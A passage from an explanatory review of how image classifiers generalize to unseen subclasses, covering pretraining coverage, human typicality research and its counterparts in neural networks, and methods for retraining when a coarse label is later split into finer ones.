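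This suggests that much of the benefit on Living-17 came from coverage, but the comparison is loose because Su and colleagues' network learned from class labels, MoCo-v2 learned without them, and the tasks differ. A million pictures is also a small pretraining collection by current standards. Pretraining did make new subclasses easier to detect. When Su and colleagues ranked pictures by how far their features were from those of familiar classes, a picture from a new subclass ranked as more novel than one from a familiar subclass 75% of the time, up from 45% without pretraining. The network could apparently represent the novelty, but it didn't get the superclass right much more often.

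The network trained from scratch did generalize to some new subclasses. Its training data contained 117 kinds of dog, and its accuracy fell only from 98.7% on those to 96.0% on new ones. With three kinds of big cat in training, accuracy fell from 96.0% on those to 5.3% on new ones. "Cat" was a separate label in this task, which may have made the new big cats especially easy to misclassify.

Dogs may be easier to classify than big cats, so Su and colleagues also varied the number of training subclasses while keeping the number of pictures per superclass fixed. Accuracy on new subclasses was 26.1% with one training subclass per superclass and 45.8% with four. A broad pretraining collection could help in the same way, by including enough similar kinds that a new one falls among them. None of these studies ran the cleanest test, which would be to remove every picture of the target subclasses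 from a large collection, pretrain on the rest, and compare the result with pretraining on an equally large collection that includes them.

### How often a concept appears in the pretraining data

Coverage is also a matter of degree, because some subclasses appear in web pictures millions of times and others hardly at all. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, estimated these frequencies for LAION-400M and LAION-2B, two public collections of captioned web pictures:

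1. They asked a language model for other names for each concept, such as "Panthera tigris" for "tiger".
2. They searched the captions for any of these names.
3. They used a second language model to discard captions that meant something else, such as ones about tiger sharks or Tiger Woods.
4. They counted the captions that remained.

Large pretraining datasets contain a long tail of very rare concepts. Networks trained on these datasets were less accurate on the rarer ImageNet classes, and the same trend appeared on eight other benchmarks. When CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names without further training, its average accuracy was between 60% and 80%, depending on the version, but its accuracy was below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake.

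Deliberate balancing has not removed the tail of rare concepts. MetaCLIP's developers collected up to 20,000 pictures for each of 500,000 search phrases, but Parashar and colleagues found that the phrases averaged about 1,200 pictures and more than half had fewer than 50. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) concluded from 27 evaluation datasets that steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more examples of a concept. It counted a pretraining picture as an example only when both the caption and an image-recognition program indicated the concept.

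These are correlations, and rare concepts may be difficult for other reasons. A night snake, for instance, looks much like other snakes. The class names are also part of the problem. Parashar and colleagues improved accuracy by replacing each class name with its most common synonym, such as replacing "cash machine" with "ATM", which is ten times as frequent in LAION. The pictures and the network's image features stayed the same, so the original name must have matched poorly with features the network already had.

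A model that is bad at naming a subclass may still assign its images to the right superclass. If it mistakes a night snake for another snake, it is wrong on ImageNet but right when the label is just "snake". To test how much coverage matters for coarse labels, researchers could count the pretraining captions that mention each target subclass in BREEDS and compare the counts with superclass accuracy on that subclass. If frequency explained most of the variation, a good BREEDS score would be a poor guide to performance on rare subclasses.

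### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published target accuracies for current vision or multimodal models on Living-17 or Entity-30. Kumar and colleagues' CLIP results date from 2022 and come from a model now several generations old, so they shouldn't be taken as the limit of what pretraining can do.

Su and colleagues published the newest BREEDS figures, for networks trained from scratch, in August 2026. On Living-17, target accuracy was 56.8% for ResNet-50, 57.3% for the newer ConvNeXt-T and 42.5% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. CLIP's ViT-B/16, which has the same basic design, scored 45 points higher with a linear probe than the ViT-B/16 trained from scratch. Vision transformers tend to do badly when trained from scratch on few images, which accounts for some of the difference, but newer designs alone have clearly not closed the gap.

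*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) used diffusion models, which learn to generate images, as classifiers, and also trained them from scratch. At the same source accuracy, they had higher target accuracy than the original BREEDS networks on both tasks. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30, where pretraining had helped less.

Other recent studies use pretrained models but test something else. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested CLIP and two ImageNet models on groups of classes formed with the BREEDS method, but it varied only the mix of groups, so no class was new at test time. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) included CLIP, GPT-4o and several other multimodal models without training them further. These models did well on simple datasets, even under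 shifts, but much worse on complex real-world ones, which include wildlife-camera photographs, satellite images and tissue slides.

A current multimodal model would very probably recognise a papillon as a dog, since the web has many captioned photos of papillons. The web has far fewer tissue slides or X-rays of subtle hip fractures with captions that identify them, so success on dog breeds is weak evidence that a model would recognise the medical subclasses that classifiers have missed.

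## Typical and atypical members of a category

A Pekinese is a dog, but many people consider a retriever a better example of one. Typicality is psychologists' term for how good an example of its category something is, and it might help predict which subclasses a classifier will get wrong. A network that learned "dog" from ordinary dogs could make more errors on breeds that resemble them less.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, used dog breeds to explain typicality to volunteers, who then rated how well pictures of cars, chairs and other objects fitted their idea of the category. Typicality also affects how quickly people categorise things. For example, they confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is one. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, note that people also recall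 typical members more often, and that different people give similar typicality ratings.

### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis thought the typical members of a category are those that share the most attributes with the rest. To test this, they had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, 20 from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. An attribute's weight was the number of things in the category that had it, and a thing's family resemblance was the sum of the weights of its attributes. Rosch and Mervis then ranked the 20 things in each category by family resemblance and compared this ranking with their ranking by typicality. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.84 and 0.94 in every category.

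No category had more than one attribute that applied to all 20 of its members. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. The five least typical fruits had none. These results are hard to reconcile with any account of classifiers in which all subclasses of a superclass share core features. Narrower categories such as "chair" and "car" had many more common attributes, so such an account should fit "dog" better than "instrument".

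Typical members also shared fewer attributes with related categories. The more attributes a picture of a car shared with trucks, buses or motorcycles, the less typical people found it (a correlation of −0.86). The correlation was −0.67 for chairs, which Rosch and Mervis compared with sofas, stools and cushions.

A member's family resemblance depends only on how common its attributes are within the category, whether or not those attributes are part of what the category's name means. By this measure, a typical pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in the X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied had a chest drain, and the untreated cases, which doctors most need to find, were atypical.

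### Prototypes and exemplars

Psychologists disagree about what people compare a new thing with. In prototype models, it is a single summary of the category, often the average member. In exemplar models, it is every member the person remembers. If d is the distance between two things in whatever features matter, simple versions of the two models are

prototype: match(x) = exp(−d(x, average member))

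exemplar: match(x) = Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)), summed over the remembered members xᵢ

The person then chooses the category with the best match. In an invented example, someone remembers four ordinary dogs at position 0 on a scale and one odd-looking dog at position 5, so the average is 1. A new dog at position 1 has a match of 1.00 in the prototype model and 1.49 in the exemplar model. For a new dog at position 5, the matches are 0.02 and 1.03. This second odd-looking dog barely matches the category in the prototype model, but its match in the exemplar model is about 70% of the average-looking dog's because the person remembers one just like it.

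The most typical member of a category doesn't have to be the average one. For a simplified network whose layers only multiply and add, Saxe and colleagues define typicality as a member's position along an axis that the network learns for the category. The most typical members are at the far end of that axis.

### Extending a property from some members to others

Typicality also affects how far people extend new information. In 1990, Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, in *Category-based induction*, studied arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions." People know little about which animals love onions, so they have to rely on what they know about the animals themselves. In the model that Osherson and colleagues proposed, an argument is stronger when the known members resemble the new one and when they cover the category well:

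strength = α · similarity + (1 − α) · coverage

Similarity here is between the new member and the known member most like it. Coverage is each member's similarity to the known member most like it, averaged over all members of the smallest category that includes both the known members and the new one. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of similarity and coverage. If the conclusion is about the whole category, strength equals coverage. People can rate similarity directly, and Osherson and colleagues published ratings for all 45 pairs of ten mammals.

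Suppose the only birds are robins, sparrows, ducks and penguins. In this invented example, robins and sparrows have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. Ducks have a similarity of 0.5 to both robins and sparrows and 0.4 to penguins, and penguins have a similarity of 0.2 to both robins and sparrows. Each kind has a similarity of 1 to itself. If someone knows only that robins have a property, coverage is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.65. The last column uses α = 0.5.

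| Birds known to have the property | Strength for all birds | Strength for ducks |
|---|---|---|
| Robins | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Penguins | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Robins and sparrows | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Robins and penguins | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Learning that robins have some property is better evidence that birds in general have it than learning that penguins do, because robins are more typical. But for someone who already knows that robins have the property, learning that penguins have it adds much more evidence than learning that sparrows do. It even strengthens the conclusion that ducks have it, although ducks are more like robins than like penguins. Su and colleagues found that, with the same number of training pictures, classifiers did better on new subclasses when the pictures came from more subclasses. This fits the pattern, although they counted subclasses and did not measure how well those subclasses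 covered the category.

### Typicality in image classifiers

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, tested whether image classifiers treat some members of a category as more typical than others, as people do. They chose 16 new pictures for each of eight ImageNet classes, including bananas, pillows and teapots, and 30 people rated how well each picture fitted its category. The average rank correlation between these ratings and the outputs of networks trained only to predict labels was 0.67 for OverFeat and AlexNet and 0.63 for GoogLeNet. Ratings from random halves of the human group correlated at 0.92, which is roughly the most a model could achieve. An older method based on simple visual features reached 0.28.

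For OverFeat, the correlation ranged from 0.82 for bananas to 0.38 for teapots, though each figure is imprecise because it is based on only 16 pictures. GoogLeNet was the most accurate classifier of the three but was not clearly better at predicting typicality, so a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have a more human-like typicality gradient.

The researchers measured typicality in two ways. One was the raw score for the correct label, which they interpret as the match between the picture's features and a prototype stored in the last layer's weights. The other was the probability that the network calculates from the scores yₖ for all the labels:

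probability of label j = exp(yⱼ) / Σ exp(yₖ)

The probability also depends on how well the picture matches rival labels, so the two measures can disagree, as these invented scores show.

| Picture | Dog score | Cat score | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 10 | 2 | 99.97% |
| Odd dog that doesn't look like a cat | 2 | −1 | 95% |
| Dog that looks a lot like a cat | 8 | 8 | 50% |

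Both measures predicted the human ratings about equally well. Lake and colleagues warn that this is not an ideal test of whether rival categories matter. The networks were trained to tell labels apart, so even the raw scores may reflect resemblance to rival categories.

Some disagreements between people and networks may come from the training data. People found rectangular bed pillows more typical than decorative couch pillows, but OverFeat rated the couch pillows higher, perhaps because ImageNet had few bed pillows. Other disagreements may come from human ideals. People ranked spotless yellow bananas highest, while OverFeat rated a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly as the spotless ones.

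Lake and colleagues studied pictures within narrow classes and left broader categories such as "dog" and "furniture" for later work. How well their results apply to dog breeds depends partly on whether similarity in a network's representations matches similarity as people judge it. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, found that image classifiers predict people's similarity judgments surprisingly well but miss some of their structure.

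### Typicality in language models

Language models have matched people less closely. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, tested 565 things in ten categories by measuring, for example, the probability that a model gives to "bird" after "A robin is a". The rank correlations between these probabilities and the typicality ratings Rosch published in 1975 were between 0.24 and 0.41. A program that only counts sequences of up to five words did about as well as several of the smaller neural models, so a good part of the correlation may come from common phrases.

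Misra and colleagues also tested induction with made-up properties. They compared the probability that language models assigned to a sentence such as "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax" and after the same statement about other birds. Language models tend to repeat phrases from the text they have just processed, which could raise the probability whatever the bird. The researchers therefore estimated this tendency from conclusions about the wrong category, such as fruit, and subtracted it. They also corrected for the effect of the premise's words in shuffled order. The corrected scores correlated with typicality at 0.27 to 0.45. Larger models generally did better on the first test but not on the second, and in both tests the models separated typical from atypical members less sharply than people do.

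Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined the features inside more than 40 language models rather than the models' predictions. They clustered 1,049 items by their features and compared the clusters with 34 human categories. Agreement averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. They also measured how close each item's features were to those of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird". In the models' input layers, this closeness correlated with human judgments of typicality at 0.38 in BERT, a small model from 2018, but below 0.15 in most of the newer models that generate text. The layers that separated categories best generally reflected typicality less well.

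Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress categories more aggressively than people do and lose nuance as a result. The typicality figures are compatible with this, but the study's main measure of compression favours the models over the human categories. The measure gives better scores to clusters whose members lie close together, and the researchers formed the models' clusters with k-means, which is designed to find such clusters.

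The distance between two words is also an indirect measure of typicality. A model could treat robins as more typical birds than penguins in its answers without placing the word "robin" near the word "bird". This may be one reason Misra and colleagues found somewhat higher correlations using models' predictions, though the two studies also tested different sets of models. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' features, so their results don't cover closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

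Results are more favourable when a prompt states which members of a category have a property. Han, Ransom and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023). *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) describes the patterns in their results as broadly human-like. It also cites a 2025 study by Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, in which category membership and similarity both helped explain the inferences of models trained to follow instructions.

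### Induction without a head start

It is hard to know how often a model's training text links a real animal to a particular property. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this by inventing both the entities and their properties. They arranged eight entities in a three-level tree, so that entities on the same branch shared properties. They then continued training existing language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with sentences about these entities.

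One other property appeared in training with only a single entity. The researchers tested the models on that entity's closest neighbour, which had never appeared with the property. They compared the probability the models gave this property with the probability the models gave properties that had appeared only with entities from other branches. The models gave a higher probability to the property from the neighbour's own branch. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. They had matched how often each fact appeared, so frequency doesn't explain the result.

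Larger models showed a weaker preference when trained on the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that these models memorise individual facts faster and so have less need to represent categories. This doesn't contradict the results for GPT-4, which was given the facts in its prompt and had been trained on far more text. A few examples in a prompt could also override the grouping a model learned in training.

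The experiment shows that language models can extend a property by similarity without help from frequency. It can't show an effect of typicality, because every entity in a balanced tree has the same number of close and distant relatives.

### Frequency and close rivals

A classifier may do badly on a subclass because the subclass is atypical, because it is rare in the training data, or because it resembles a rival category. These causes often occur together but can occur separately. For example, a rare breed can look like an ordinary dog, and a common breed such as the dachshund can have an unusual shape. *Nature of Categories*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, notes that tables are much more typical furniture than rugs, although its author encounters both every day. According to the chapter, frequency has some effect on typicality but matters less than family resemblance.

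Rosch and Mervis separated these influences in people by inventing categories of letter strings. Volunteers learned to sort 12 strings into two categories, and each string appeared equally often. One of the categories was:

JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

J appears in one of these strings, X in two, P in three, H in four and M in five, so JXPHM has a family resemblance score of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. PHMQB scores 21. The volunteers saw the letters of each string in a scrambled order. The two categories shared no letters, so the strings did not differ in how similar they were to the other category. In a second experiment, Rosch and Mervis gave all the strings in a category the same family resemblance score but varied how many letters each shared with the other category.

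| Strings | Errors while learning | Response time | Typicality (6 = most typical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High family resemblance, no overlap with rival | 2.8 | 560 ms | 5.0 |
| Low family resemblance, no overlap with rival | 5.5 | 692 ms | 2.1 |
| Equal family resemblance, low overlap | 7.1 | 909 ms | 5.3 |
| Equal family resemblance, high overlap | 12.6 | 1,125 ms | 1.8 |

Low family resemblance and overlap with a rival category can therefore each make a member seem atypical, and slow people down, even when all members are equally frequent. The frequency of attributes still matters, since the letter string PHMQB is typical only because its letters are common in the category. Similarly, in Hong and colleagues' theory of hard pictures, training on coarse labels favours the features that most pictures share.

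The evidence on image classifiers is less clear. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment used equally common subclasses, which ruled out rarity as the cause of the gaps, but it can't show whether the weaker subclasses were atypical of their own superclass or too similar to another.

Rarity also can't explain why a network trained from scratch does better on some unseen subclasses than others, since none of them appeared in training. Resemblance to the training subclasses seems to matter, because networks did worst on the hard BREEDS splits, where the unseen subclasses are least like the training ones. Competing labels probably matter too. Su and colleagues' network misclassified nearly all the new big cats, perhaps because "cat" was a separate label.

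Human typicality ratings may be a poor guide to these failures because people and networks have seen different samples of dogs. In Living-17, networks learn "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese, and a breed that most people find typical could be quite unlike either. Researchers could collect typicality ratings for every target subclass in BREEDS and compare how well accuracy is predicted by those ratings, by distance from the source subclasses, and by distance from the nearest rival superclass. For pretrained networks, they would also need to count how often each subclass appeared in the pretraining data.

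### Error or reasonable doubt

Suppose a network gives a 99% probability of "dog" to a picture of a retriever and 70% to one of a Pekinese. If the probability is supposed to reflect category membership, this difference looks like an error, since a Pekinese is as much a dog as a retriever is. People distinguish typicality from membership. They may take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird, but they still answer correctly. One of the older datasets that Shani and colleagues used has separate ratings for how typical an item is of a category and how certain people are that it belongs.

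The network classifies using only the picture. If 70 of every 100 pictures with similar features show dogs and the other 30 show long-haired cats, then 70% is the correct probability for "dog", and training the network to output 99% would make it overconfident. Better features might separate the Pekinese from the cats, but until the network has them, an uncertain prediction is reasonable.

Developers can check which description fits by comparing the network's confidence with its accuracy on atypical pictures. If it is right on 95% of the atypical pictures to which it assigns about 70% confidence, it is underconfident and needs correcting. On subclasses missing from training, the usual problem is overconfidence, as in Su and colleagues' networks.

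It is more reasonable to doubt that an atypical member has a property than to doubt that it belongs to the category. A Pekinese is a dog by definition, but being a bird doesn't guarantee that a penguin has a kind of bone that biologists have so far found only in robins. A person or a model that extends the property only weakly to penguins is responding sensibly to limited evidence.

Even when an uncertain score is reasonable, converting it to a yes or a no can do harm. The hip-fracture network, for example, had apparently detected some sign of many of the fractures it missed. A program that sent such uncertain cases to a radiologist would find some of the fractures that a fixed threshold misses, but the radiologist would have more images to read.

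## When a label already in use is later split

A classifier may have sorted pictures into "dog" and "cat" for years before its operators need to tell Dalmatians from terriers. The old training pictures have only the label "dog". A similar change happened to Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs for research on self-driving cars, which went from 66 classes in its first version to 124 in its second. The old class "billboard", for example, became separate classes for advertisements, shop signs and information signs.

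Relabelling every old picture and training a new network would avoid most of the difficulties, but this is expensive, and the developers may no longer have the pictures. Researchers have studied three main forms of the problem: incremental implicitly-refined classification (IIRC), coarse-to-fine few-shot learning, and learning with evolving class ontologies, where an ontology is a list of classes and the relations between them. The three forms differ in what the developers still have and in what counts as a correct answer.

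| | Old pictures available | New labelled pictures | Correct answer for a Dalmatian |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIRC | usually 20 per class | hundreds per subclass | "dog" and "Dalmatian" |
| Coarse-to-fine few-shot | none | one or five per subclass | "Dalmatian" |
| Evolving class ontologies | all, with coarse labels | as many as the old ones | "Dalmatian" |

### How learning "Dalmatian" can damage "dog"

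Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Splitting a label makes this worse. Because a classifier's probabilities usually add up to 100%, a new output for "Dalmatian" competes with "dog". Suppose the network gives a picture of a Dalmatian 90% for "dog", 5% for "cat" and 5% for "Dalmatian". Training on the label "Dalmatian" pushes each other label's score down in proportion to its probability, so it pushes "dog" down 18 times as hard as "cat", even though the animal is still a dog.

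Developers can avoid competition between labels by giving each one its own yes-or-no output, but the network may then assign "Dalmatian" without also assigning "dog". They can also calculate the probability of "dog" by adding up the probabilities of the breeds. This keeps the labels consistent, but it works only if the list of breeds covers every dog.

A common defence against forgetting is distillation, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's answers. Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *CLEO*, explain why this backfires after a split. Their networks label every pixel of a street scene. Suppose the old network gives a pixel 90% for "vehicle" and 10% for "road", and the new one correctly gives 85% for "bicycle", 5% for "vehicle" and 10% for "road". Ordinary distillation compares only the old labels. Among those, the new network now favours "road" by two to one, so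 it incurs a large penalty for a correct answer. Muralidhara and colleagues instead add the new parts back to their parent before comparing:

p(old "vehicle") = p("vehicle") + p("bicycle") + any other new parts

This gives 90%, exactly as before, and the new network incurs no extra penalty.

They tested the method on Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, by splitting seven broad classes into 19 over several steps. The table shows the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. A "retained" class is what remains of a parent class after some of its parts have become separate classes.

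| Method | Unsplit | Split | Retained | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the new labels only | 0.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Best earlier method (PLOP) | 86.0 | 31.9 | 15.5 | 28.1 |
| Distillation with summed probabilities | 90.2 | 42.3 | 35.8 | 40.6 |
| Training on all final labels at once | 90.3 | 61.2 | 48.0 | 55.6 |

The gain was large on retained classes, where earlier methods forgot the most. There was almost no gain on the real Mapillary revision, where the method scored 21.4 and an older one 21.3. When the researchers introduced the same Mapillary classes over ten steps instead of one, the score fell to 6.5.

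### Answering with both labels

*IIRC* (Abdelsalam, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2020) requires a network to keep the old label and add the new one. It arranges the classes of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in two levels, grouping classes that look alike into superclasses. In the CIFAR version, the network first learns ten superclasses, then five more labels in each of 21 later rounds. A superclass always comes before its subclasses. Each training picture has only its label from the current round, and a fifth of each subclass's pictures appear twice, for example first as "bear" and later as "polar bear". At test time, the network must give every correct label it has been taught so far.

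The score for a picture multiplies two fractions:

score = (correct labels given / all labels that are either correct or given) × (correct labels given / labels given)

For a Dalmatian, predicting only "dog" scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.50. Predicting "dog, Dalmatian, terrier" scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44, and "Dalmatian, cat" scores 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.17. The second fraction stops a network from scoring well by predicting every label.

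| Method | Average score after the last round, CIFAR version |
|---|---|
| Keep all old pictures and update their labels | 0.63 |
| Keep all old pictures with their original labels | 0.35 |
| iCaRL (20 old pictures per class, with distillation) | 0.15 |
| Replay of 20 old pictures per class | 0.13 |
| LUCIR (replay, with distillation of features) | 0.06 |

The first two methods had the same pictures and started at about the same score, so the difference between them comes from the labels, not from having too few old pictures. In this setup the network has a yes-or-no output for each label. An old picture of a polar bear labeled only "bear" presumably trains it to output "no" for "polar bear", while new pictures train it to output "yes".

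The methods also failed in different ways. After ten rounds, simple replay predicted almost only the five newest labels. LUCIR kept the superclasses but learned few of the new subclasses. A version of iCaRL labeled every whale as an aquatic mammal and 94% of pickup trucks as vehicles, so it had learned those links from subclass to superclass. But it also labeled 48% of aquatic mammals as whales, when only 20% were, and 44% of vehicles as pickup trucks, when only 12.5% were. A test that checked only whether Dalmatians are still labeled as dogs would miss this second error, where other dogs are labeled as Dalmatians.

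### One example of each new subclass

Developers may have only a few pictures of each new subclass. Xiang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-To-Fine Incremental Few-Shot Learning*, trained a network on pictures labelled by superclass, discarded those pictures, and then introduced subclasses in batches. On Living-17, the network was given one labelled picture for each of 68 subclasses, about ten at a time. The correct answer for a test picture appears to be its subclass if that subclass has been introduced, and its superclass otherwise. The label "dog" would then gradually narrow to dogs whose breed has not yet been introduced.

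Their method, Knowe, works as follows:

1. Train the features on the coarse labels, with an added loss that pushes apart different pictures with the same label to limit class collapse.
2. Freeze the features.
3. For each new subclass, add a set of weights to the last layer and train only those. The weights for all earlier labels stay fixed.
4. Scale every set of weights, and the features, to length 1 before calculating scores.

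The last step matters because the newest weights tend to grow longest. Suppose a terrier's features match the "terrier" weights at 0.9 and the newer "Dalmatian" weights at 0.4. If the "Dalmatian" weights are three times as long, the raw scores are 0.9 and 1.2, and the network predicts "Dalmatian". With equal lengths, "terrier" has the higher score.

The researchers measured average accuracy over all stages, including the first, which has only superclasses. They also calculated a forgetting rate from the share of earlier accuracy that the network loses. If accuracy on superclasses falls from 90% to 45%, the rate for superclasses is 0.5. The overall rate combines the superclass rate with losses on earlier subclasses. The table gives the results on Living-17.

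| Version | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Knowe | 54.6% | 0.33 |
| Features not frozen | 50.7% | 0.35 |
| No loss pushing apart pictures with the same label | 40.1% | 0.50 |
| Weights not scaled to equal length | 30.8% | 0.57 |
| Earlier last-layer weights not frozen | 22.1% | 0.66 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.7% | 0.66 |

The average accuracy for ordinary fine-tuning is misleadingly high because it includes 94.5% from the first stage. Accuracy dropped to 11.9% after the first batch of subclasses and never recovered. Knowe's accuracy fell from 94.2% to a low of 40.3% and ended at 53.5%, which is respectable for 68 subclasses with one example each. Most of the forgetting evidently came from changes to the last layer, since freezing the weights it had already learned made far more difference than freezing the features.

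Later work has improved accuracy more than it has reduced forgetting. In *Hyperbolic Coarse-to-Fine Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, Dai and Xiang (2025) moved the features into hyperbolic space, which has more room for the branches of a tree, and generated extra training examples. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.5%, but forgetting stayed at 0.42. On satellite images, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 59.1% and forgetting fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

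### Relabel the old pictures or label new ones

After a label is split, developers who can label a fixed number of pictures can either relabel old ones or label new ones. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) compares the two options. On CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses are split into 100 subclasses, with 10,000 pictures labelled before the split and 10,000 after. On iNaturalist, 123 biological orders are split into 810 species, with 50,000 pictures labelled each time. The developers keep all the old pictures, and the only measure is accuracy on the new labels, with every subclass weighted equally.

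| Training data after the split | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Old pictures, relabelled | 65.3% | 71.3% |
| New pictures with subclass labels | 65.8% | 73.6% |
| New pictures, plus old ones with their labels ignored | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| New pictures, plus old ones used to train a separate superclass output | 68.7% | 83.0% |
| New pictures, plus old labels used to constrain the subclass answer | 70.4% | 84.3% |
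| Old and new pictures, all with subclass labels | 71.3% | 84.5% |

Labelling new pictures was slightly better even when the network ignored the old ones, and much better when it used them. The old coarse labels provided 98% of the improvement that relabelling another 50,000 pictures would have brought on iNaturalist, and 84% on CIFAR-100. The last row isn't a strict upper limit, because training on the hierarchy could have improved that network too.

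This seems to conflict with IIRC, where keeping the original labels cut the score from 0.63 to 0.35. One important difference between the experiments is how training interprets the old labels. Lin and colleagues treat "dog" as "one of the breeds of dog", which remains true after the split. If training instead treats every missing label as negative, an old picture of a Dalmatian labeled only "dog" becomes a negative example of "Dalmatian".

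Freezing the features did no harm in Xiang and colleagues' tests, but in Lin and colleagues' tests it gave only 50.8% on iNaturalist, compared with 73.6% for fine-tuning the whole network and 65.7% for training a new one. A network can learn better features from dozens of pictures per subclass, but it can learn little from one. Lin and colleagues also trained their first network without a loss term designed to preserve differences within a superclass.

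Their advice to label new pictures assumes that this costs the same as relabelling old ones. They argue that dataset builders usually relabel from scratch to avoid repeating old errors. But someone who already knows that a picture shows a dog can skip hundreds of other labels, and new pictures may cost money to collect. A hospital might also have to wait years for new pictures of a rare disease.

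### What an old label still rules out

Suppose an old picture is labeled "dog", and a network that has since learned some breeds gives it the probabilities in the second column of this invented example.

| Label | Network's probability | Probability given that it is a dog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 30% | 60% | +30 |
| Terrier | 15% | 30% | +15 |
| Poodle | 5% | 10% | +5 |
| Persian cat | 40% | 0% | −40 |
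| Siamese cat | 10% | 0% | −10 |

The network's best guess is a Persian cat, which the old label rules out. Setting the probabilities of both cat breeds to zero leaves a total of 50%, and dividing each remaining breed's probability by 0.5 gives the third column. Lin and colleagues call this conditioning. The developers can then train on the picture as a probable Dalmatian. A stricter method, filtering, discards the picture because the network's best guess contradicts the old label.

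The developers can also train on the old label without choosing a breed, using only the superclass part of the loss that Pirovano and colleagues split in two:

−log(p(Dalmatian) + p(terrier) + p(poodle)) = −log 0.5 = 0.69

This loss pushes each label's score up or down in proportion to the last column of the table. It pushes dalmatian up twice as much as terrier because the network had already given dalmatian twice the probability. If the picture shows a terrier, the coarse label corrects the confusion with cats but raises the score of the wrong breed, dalmatian, the most. Only pictures with breed labels can correct that mistake.

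Conditioning can also turn a weak guess into a confident one. If the network assigns 99% to cats, 0.8% to Dalmatian and 0.2% to terrier, conditioning on the label "dog" raises Dalmatian to 80%. This may be why conditioning did worse than filtering when Lin and colleagues split the iNaturalist labels three times in succession. With the same underlying method, final accuracy was 85.3% with filtering and 78.8% with conditioning, though the two had been about equal after a single split.

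The calculation also assumes that the new labels cover every dog. If the operators have named only Dalmatians and terriers, an old picture of a poodle is relabelled as one or the other. They also need an "other dog" label, whose meaning changes each time they name another breed. *General Classification for Digital Knowledge* (2026) describes a filing system for written works that creates such a label automatically. When at least 12 new works in a class form a distinct group, the system makes the class a parent with two subclasses, one for the new group and one for the rest. The second subclass keeps the old name with "(general)" added.

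### Trees that keep changing

IIRC and coarse-to-fine few-shot learning both require a superclass to come before its subclasses, but a naturalist may report a species before anyone has entered its family. *Online Continual Learning with Dynamic Label Hierarchies* (Wang, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets labels arrive at any level and in any order. The system looks up each new label's relations in a source such as WordNet or a language model. Inserting a new level can move two former siblings far apart in the tree, which disrupts training methods that penalise errors by tree distance.

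On iNaturalist, a classifier on frozen features ended with 26.8% accuracy on species, compared with 11.6% for one that kept adapting its features. But the adapting classifier had higher accuracy averaged over all levels and the whole training run, 71.7% against 67.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting coarse labels requires features that keep adjusting as new subclasses arrive, while these changes do more harm to predictions of fine labels. Their method, which combines both classifiers and arranges features to match the label tree, reached 40.1% on species and 78.3% on the average. For aircraft and birds, frozen features did better than adapting ones on both measures.

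They also removed 40% of the tree's links, which lowered the average over all levels from 78.1% to 75.9%. Replacing 40% with wrong links lowered it to 73.1%. Species accuracy hardly changed. A developer who is unsure where a new subclass belongs may therefore do better to leave it unattached for a while than to guess.

Text classifiers face the same problem. *Taxonomy Maintenance In The Wild Over Evolving Scholarly Data* (2026) points out that when the hierarchy of research topics changes, developers can't just replay old training examples, because the correct answers have changed too. The problem arose on a large scale when hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) used a standard mapping tool to convert the older codes on hospital discharge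 summaries. Such a tool makes the labels uniform, but where a new code is more specific than the old one, a person or program has to go back to the notes for the missing detail.

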